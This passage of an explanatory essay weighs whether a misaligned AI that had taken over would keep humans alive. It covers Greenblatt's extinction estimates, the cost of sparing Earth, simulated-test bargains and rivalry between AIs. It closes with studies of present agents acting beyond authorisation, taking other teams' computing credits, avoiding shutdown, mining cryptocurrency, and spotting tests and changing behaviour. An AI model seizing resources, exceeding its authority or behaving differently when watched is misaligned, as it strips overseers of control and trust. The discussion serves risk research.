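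Greenblatt has a simpler concern in mind, respect for what existing creatures want. Suppose humans met aliens who didn't want their planet replaced with computers. Greenblatt doubts that humans would do anything to them as bad as killing them. A commenter replied by imagining a planet of conscious beings who plan to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand to stop them by force. That may be so, but these humans would be trying to save the aliens' children rather than killing anyone to gain a quarter of a galaxy.

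#### Payment from somebody else

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else would give it something in return. In the simplest case, the AI later meets an alien civilisation that would trade for living humans, or for a record of them.

In other versions, the AI never has to meet the buyer. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their own world could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a test. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007.

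The sums involved can be very small. If the AI thinks there is a probability p that it is in a test, and the reward is a share r of a universe, sparing the Earth is worthwhile when

p × r > c,

where c is the cost of sparing it. For a month's delay, c is 1.7 × 10^−11. Even if the AI thought the chance of a test was only one in a million, a reward of one part in 50,000 would be enough.

The formula leaves out other bidders. A commenter compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, which is weaker if there are many possible gods. Some buyers might want humans to live freely, while others might pay for a perfectly preserved frozen copy of them, which wouldn't need a habitable planet. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death. Soares has argued that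 such schemes won't save humanity, though he thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

One commenter suggested that an AI would spare its creators to show other superintelligences that it could be trusted, and asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires were going to find out. Another replied that superintelligences would regard humans as a type of rock, and that mistreating rocks doesn't damage anyone's reputation for honesty.

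### Peaches, apples and galaxies

The most important objection to Christiano and Greenblatt is that an AI could care slightly about something and still give up nothing for it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. In the same way, an AI might like the Earth a little and still always prefer whatever it could do with one more galaxy.

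The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Suppose an AI expects to control R galaxies and gets a bonus if it spares the Earth. Its goal might take either of these forms:

U = R + v, or U = ln R + w,

where v and w are the sizes of the bonus. Sparing the Earth reduces R by a share c. An AI with the first goal spares the Earth only if v is greater than c × R, which for a month's delay means that it must value the Earth more than about a quarter of a galaxy. That is something like 25 billion stars. An AI with the second goal spares the Earth if w is greater than about c, and the number of galaxies no longer matters. A bonus of one part in 50 billion would do.

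Greenblatt denied relying on diminishing returns, and said that the commenter was describing "slight preferences" rather than slight caring. Greenblatt uses slight caring to mean being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much could be done with that share. An agent could behave this way because it has a logarithmic utility function or a rule against killing. Greenblatt observes that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to do the most good overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

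Greenblatt conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would not keep humans alive. One critic thought that any truly advanced mind would be like this. People give roughly the same weight to a problem whether it affects a thousand birds or a million, and the critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share this habit, because the habit would damage too many of its other abilities. But people's refusal to kill for gain isn't just a failure to account for scale, since many would still refuse after someone had shown them the calculation.

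The commenter who wrote about fruit also argued that an AI choosing at random, with a bias towards what it valued most, would sometimes choose to save the Earth but might not follow through. Saving the Earth takes a long plan, and the AI could change its mind at every step. If it had a 10% chance of continuing at each of ten steps, its chance of finishing would be one in ten billion. This is a problem only if the AI keeps reconsidering instead of committing to a plan.

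If slight motives can affect what the AI does, strange ones can too. It might slightly prefer an Earth with a bigger economy, a more beautiful Earth, or one full of rewarding work for personal assistants. Greenblatt answers that keeping people alive takes so few resources that the AI could do it alongside most of these projects. But this only supports the claim that people would survive, and many of the projects would still ruin the planet.

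Another reader worried that the AI might care equally about the Earth and countless other things. There would have to be a great many of them to crowd out the Earth, since a million concerns that each took a billionth of the AI's resources would use only a thousandth of the total. The same reader thought that the AI might look for the best use of each solar system, and that humans might never come first. This is the argument about peaches again, and it depends on whether the AI's goal looks more like the first formula or the second. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic after the discussion.

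### When the price stops being small

All these estimates assume a patient AI with no rivals. Greenblatt's first exception is an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of the value at stake if it were delayed by a month. Such an AI wouldn't have to be very impatient by human standards. An agent that values everything 0.0012% less for each year of delay loses about a millionth of the value in a month. At 3% a year, an ordinary rate for judging public investments, it loses a quarter of a per cent in a month, about 150 million times as much as it loses from the lost galaxies.

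An AI that discounted the future at 3% would also care very little about other galaxies. It would value a joule that arrives in a thousand years at less than a ten-trillionth of a joule today. Power it could get in the next few decades would be worth far more to it, and a covered Earth might supply most of that. Dhoot and colleagues found that training AIs to be cautious with money also made them favour immediate rewards, so impatience could arise by accident. Greenblatt offers partial reassurance, arguing that an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

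An AI that cared slightly about humans might also neglect to keep Earth habitable. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, because even a task that needs few resources takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know that it cared slightly about humans and let them die anyway.

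An AI competing with other AIs could lose much more by leaving Earth habitable. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it can give one of them a much larger share of the resources. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Suppose that two AIs each own half of all industry, that their industry doubles every month, and that one of them pauses for a month to protect the Earth. Its rival is then twice its size. If they later divide the galaxies in proportion to their strength, the AI that paused gets a third of them instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, rather than one part in 60 billion. After a six-month pause, it would get only one part in 65. The Earth might not be any safer either, because the rival could go on building there.

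Soares expects few such contests, because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead early. Another commenter pointed out that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations. But if the AIs could make agreements they all trusted, they could also agree to accept the same month's delay, so that none would fall behind. Each would lose only its share of a quarter of a galaxy, and an AI that cared about the Earth could offer to compensate the others.

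## How people estimate the likelihood of these outcomes

An AI would probably give up very little by leaving the Earth habitable, but that doesn't show how likely an AI is to do it. Several people have tried to estimate the likelihood, partly from calculations of energy, heat and delay, which are easy to mistake for predictions.

### Limits, designs and forecasts

A physical upper limit is the most that the laws of nature allow, such as the roughly 6.4 × 10^16 watts that perfect solar panels over the whole Earth would yield. A feasible design is a plan that someone could carry out with materials and machines engineers know how to make. Covering the Earth with ordinary panels comes fairly close to being feasible, if aluminium replaces most of the silver and copper. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability. Sutskever made a forecast when he called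 a covered Earth "pretty likely".

Physical limits can rule out a forecast, but they can't show that it will come true, because most of what physics allows never happens. You can reject a prediction that panels on the ground will rival the Sun's output without knowing anything about an AI's goals. But when Fremlin calculated that the Earth could shed the body heat of 60,000 trillion people, nobody took this as a prediction that the population would grow that large.

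The argument that an AI would leave the Earth alone can slide from a limit to a forecast in three steps:

1. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives.
2. Machines could turn Mercury into a swarm of collectors and catch most of that light within decades.
3. So a superintelligence will build the swarm and leave the Earth alone.

The figure for sunlight is reliable. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm design depends on machines that can make all their own parts without melting Mercury's surface. The forecast assumes that the AI would want that much energy, choose this way of getting it, and keep off the Earth in the meantime. People who expect a covered Earth can similarly go from calculating how much power panels could collect to assuming that an AI would install them.

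Each extra assumption lowers the probability of a forecast. Someone who is 80% sure of each of four assumptions, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of the forecast.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, and argue that each step from one to the next needs its own evidence. They decline to give a probability of extinction, and advise comparing the routes behind two estimates before comparing the numbers.

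### Greenblatt's chain of probabilities

Ryan Greenblatt did give probabilities, in the 2025 notes on takeover deaths published by Redwood Research. They all assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Greenblatt called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but the reasoning is explicit enough to reconstruct:

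1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because someone else would reward it.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing against rivals. Greenblatt lowers this to 15%, because the AI might have a much stronger motive.
3. The motive therefore exists and is enough in 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of takeovers. That leaves 28% in which industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.
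4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, so Greenblatt settles on about 25%. This includes a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone.
5. An AI that actively wants people dead adds a 4% chance of extinction, and killing during the takeover itself adds about 5%. The total is 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%.
6. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die. This adds 26 percentage points, for expected deaths of about 50%.

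Greenblatt doesn't show how the 25% in the fourth step leads to a 15% chance of extinction. But 15% is also the chance that the AI has no motive to keep people alive, and Greenblatt thinks everyone would die in that case. The published figures fit a simple model in which expansion kills everyone if the AI has no such motive, 70% of people if the motive isn't enough, and 9% otherwise. The 70% and 9% follow from Greenblatt's breakdown of the deaths.

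The table uses this model to vary two inputs, leaving the other causes of death as they were.

| Chance of a slight motive | Chance that it isn't enough | Extinction from all causes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 22% | 51% |
| 85% | 50% | 22% | 64% |
| 50% | 15% | 54% | 71% |
| 12.5% | 15% | 89% | 93% |

The last row reflects the view of one reader of the notes, who accepted the basic argument but couldn't put the chance of an AI caring even slightly above 10% to 15%. Most of that chance came from possible trade with aliens. The reader argued that if alignment work had gone well enough to make an AI care about actual people, there would have been no takeover, and that a half-successful attempt would be more likely to produce an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans praising its work. Greenblatt thinks some respect for what existing creatures want could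 arise without any special effort. This disagreement alone moves the estimated chance of extinction from 22% to 89%.

The second row may understate the effect of an insufficient motive. An AI that always preferred another galaxy, as in the objection about peaches and apples, would save nobody. Counting every case in which the motive isn't enough as extinction would raise the 22% in that row to 61%.

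None of these figures is the chance that an AI would cover the Earth. Greenblatt counts people as survivors if the AI ruins the planet but keeps them in shelters. The chance that expansion ruins the Earth is therefore probably higher than 25%, though Greenblatt doesn't estimate it.

### A reply that reaches 89%

A later reply on an online forum put expected deaths, given a takeover, at about 89%. Its writer began with three possible results of superintelligence, whether or not there is a takeover:

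- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people;
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

The reply doesn't explain how these lead to 89%. The figure follows if only the first two results count as takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89%. That calculation would leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt includes. If such takeovers made up 29 of the remaining 63 percentage points, expected deaths from a takeover would be 33 ÷ 66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's estimate. The reply also groups a few survivors in a zoo with extinction, which Greenblatt doesn't.

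The reply also disagrees on substance. It expects either few deaths or nearly total ones, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids would limit deaths until they failed, after which deaths would soar. The reply compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This comparison also measures deadliness only among cases in which someone dies.

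In Greenblatt's takeover scenario, the AI already has effectively all power, so the fighting would be over before its industry threatened the oceans. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt added that an AI could gain power gradually, and that killing many people early would only make its success less certain. Human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Another commenter answered that coup leaders spare people because they want a population to rule, and an AI wouldn't need one. That seems right once the AI has enough robots, but an AI that still depended on human workers would have a reason to keep most of them alive.

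Another argument in the reply is that a rogue AI might not calculate carefully. Today's models often seem confused or deluded when they defy people, and a confused superintelligence might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed it. That would also greatly weaken the inefficiency argument, because such an AI might cover the Earth even when it had better options.

### Sorting extinctions by who intended them

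*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, without giving probabilities. It sorts these scenarios by who meant to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes in the earliest.

They illustrate each category with a story. In the one where nobody intends any deaths, ordinary industrial growth causes them. Robots become common from 2027, win legal rights, and take over nearly all paid work in the 2030s. They buy mostly from each other and make up most of the voters. In more and more places, farming earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of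 farming.

In this story, the Earth ends up close to covered without anyone seizing power. The robots become dominant through work, trade and elections, so Greenblatt's figures probably leave out this route. Estimating the total chance of extinction from AI would mean multiplying Greenblatt's 25% by the chance of a takeover, then adding the chance of extinction through routes like this one.

Robots elect the governments in the story, which is why those governments don't protect the farms. The story includes no reason for replacing crops with panels while sunnier deserts are empty, though panels might spread to farmland once the deserts were full.

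The taxonomy can show whether a plan to prevent extinction has overlooked a type of cause, but it is less informative about what would physically happen. In the story where an AI intends to kill, the AIs harvest all living things, including people, for fuel and building material. An indifferent AI that starved people by covering their fields would belong in the category where nobody intends deaths, although the planet might end up in much the same state. The five categories are not necessarily equally likely, and a detailed story can make a route to extinction seem more probable than it is.

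### What newly dominant species did to others

Another method is to count how often similar events in the past ended badly. Forecasters call these events a reference class. They start with the frequency of bad outcomes, then adjust it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AI, including earlier inventions and faulty products. The most heavily weighted is the arrival of a species much more capable than those around it.

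Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of other species that die out in the first fifty years after such an arrival range from 0 to 67%, with an arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a geometric mean of 0.5%. The 67% is the share of large-animal genera (groups of closely related species) that died out after humans arrived.

The means are much lower partly because Freitas-Groff also counted other intelligent animals. Great apes and other primates are more intelligent than most animals, but as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no species besides humans has caused widespread extinction. Dividing 67% by the four genera of great apes gives 17%, and dividing it by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%. Freitas-Groff lists both results as further estimates, though they are based on the same extinctions as the 67%.

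The choice of mean also affects the combined estimate. The arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Freitas-Groff used, gives only about 3%, because very small estimates influence it much more.

The estimates based on apes seem irrelevant to an AI that has already taken over, because such an AI controls the world's resources by definition and gorillas never did. The estimates based on humans alone are 67% of large animal genera, 50% of large animal species, 34% of large and medium-sized mammals, and the 16% of all mammal species that Freitas-Groff projected could die out within a century.

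Even these figures are shares of many species, so using them as a probability of human extinction treats humanity like an animal picked at random from the list. Humans are more adaptable than mammoths were, but also more of a threat. Humans killed other animals partly through hunting and disease, which might have little to do with AI. Freitas-Groff answers that these are all examples of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours.

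The study may be more informative about land than about extinction. Its average estimates across all the reference classes are that superhuman AI would control 16% to 26% of the resources humans now have, and would have a 0.03% to 4% chance of causing human extinction by 2070. These figures are conditional on the invention of superhuman AI, not on a takeover, so they don't contradict Greenblatt's 25%. Freitas-Groff offered them as starting points, and wrote in the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that the exercise had lowered a personal estimate of the chance of extinction, though it was still higher than the study's.

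### What present AI agents do with resources

Researchers can test directly whether today's AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, use more resources than they need. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wasted about 18% of the tokens, or word fragments, they produced. An AI judge marked text that seemed unnecessary, and the researchers tested its choices by deleting such text while an agent worked. Deleting 41% of one model's reasoning on software tasks left its success rate at about 89%.

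They also found that the share of waste and total use can move in opposite directions, so agents can seem more efficient by this measure while showing less restraint. When they cut agents off from the internet, the agents produced much more text as they kept trying to get around the problem. But the judge marked a smaller share of that text as waste, because each attempt looked reasonable when the agent made it.

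Other tests look at whether agents exceed their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. In *ClawsBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 created at least 23 permanent filters when asked for a one-time mailbox clean-up. Going beyond the intended task accounted for 7.5% of reported failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026).

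Most of this overreach is mild. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, scored three models from 1 (least worrying) to 10 (most worrying), and their averages were between 1.38 and 1.53. They distinguish overeagerness, in which an agent goes too far in pursuing the user's goal, from scheming, in which it pursues a different goal. An AI takeover would be much closer to scheming.

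The most relevant experiment tests whether agents break rules to get resources or avoid being shut down. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks with a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud-computing credits without approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Blocking the permitted route raised the number from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs, but telling the models that success was critical had no effect. When a shortcut was allowed, the models used it more often if it helped with the task.

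This fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's expectation that agents will seek resources when resources are useful. But two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, and two other models never took a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that they measured behaviour, not underlying goals. In most of the confirmed cases, the model had tried the official route before breaking the rules.

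*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that, during training at Alibaba, an agent diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining, which nobody had requested and the task did not require. This shows that training can produce unrequested uses of resources, but not that the agent had a lasting desire for resources.

Good behaviour by weak systems is also limited evidence that strong ones will behave well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an AI with a fixed goal causes a catastrophe because it is extraordinarily competent, while simple or random behaviour is safe. An agent with a dangerous goal might therefore look harmless until it became much more capable.

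Greenblatt's estimate depends most on whether an AI would give up something it wants for people it cares about only slightly, and none of these experiments measures that. Researchers could test it by offering a model increasingly large rewards for harming someone and seeing whether it eventually accepts. But Lim and Neo note that capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour, and the offer of a galaxy would be hard to make believable.
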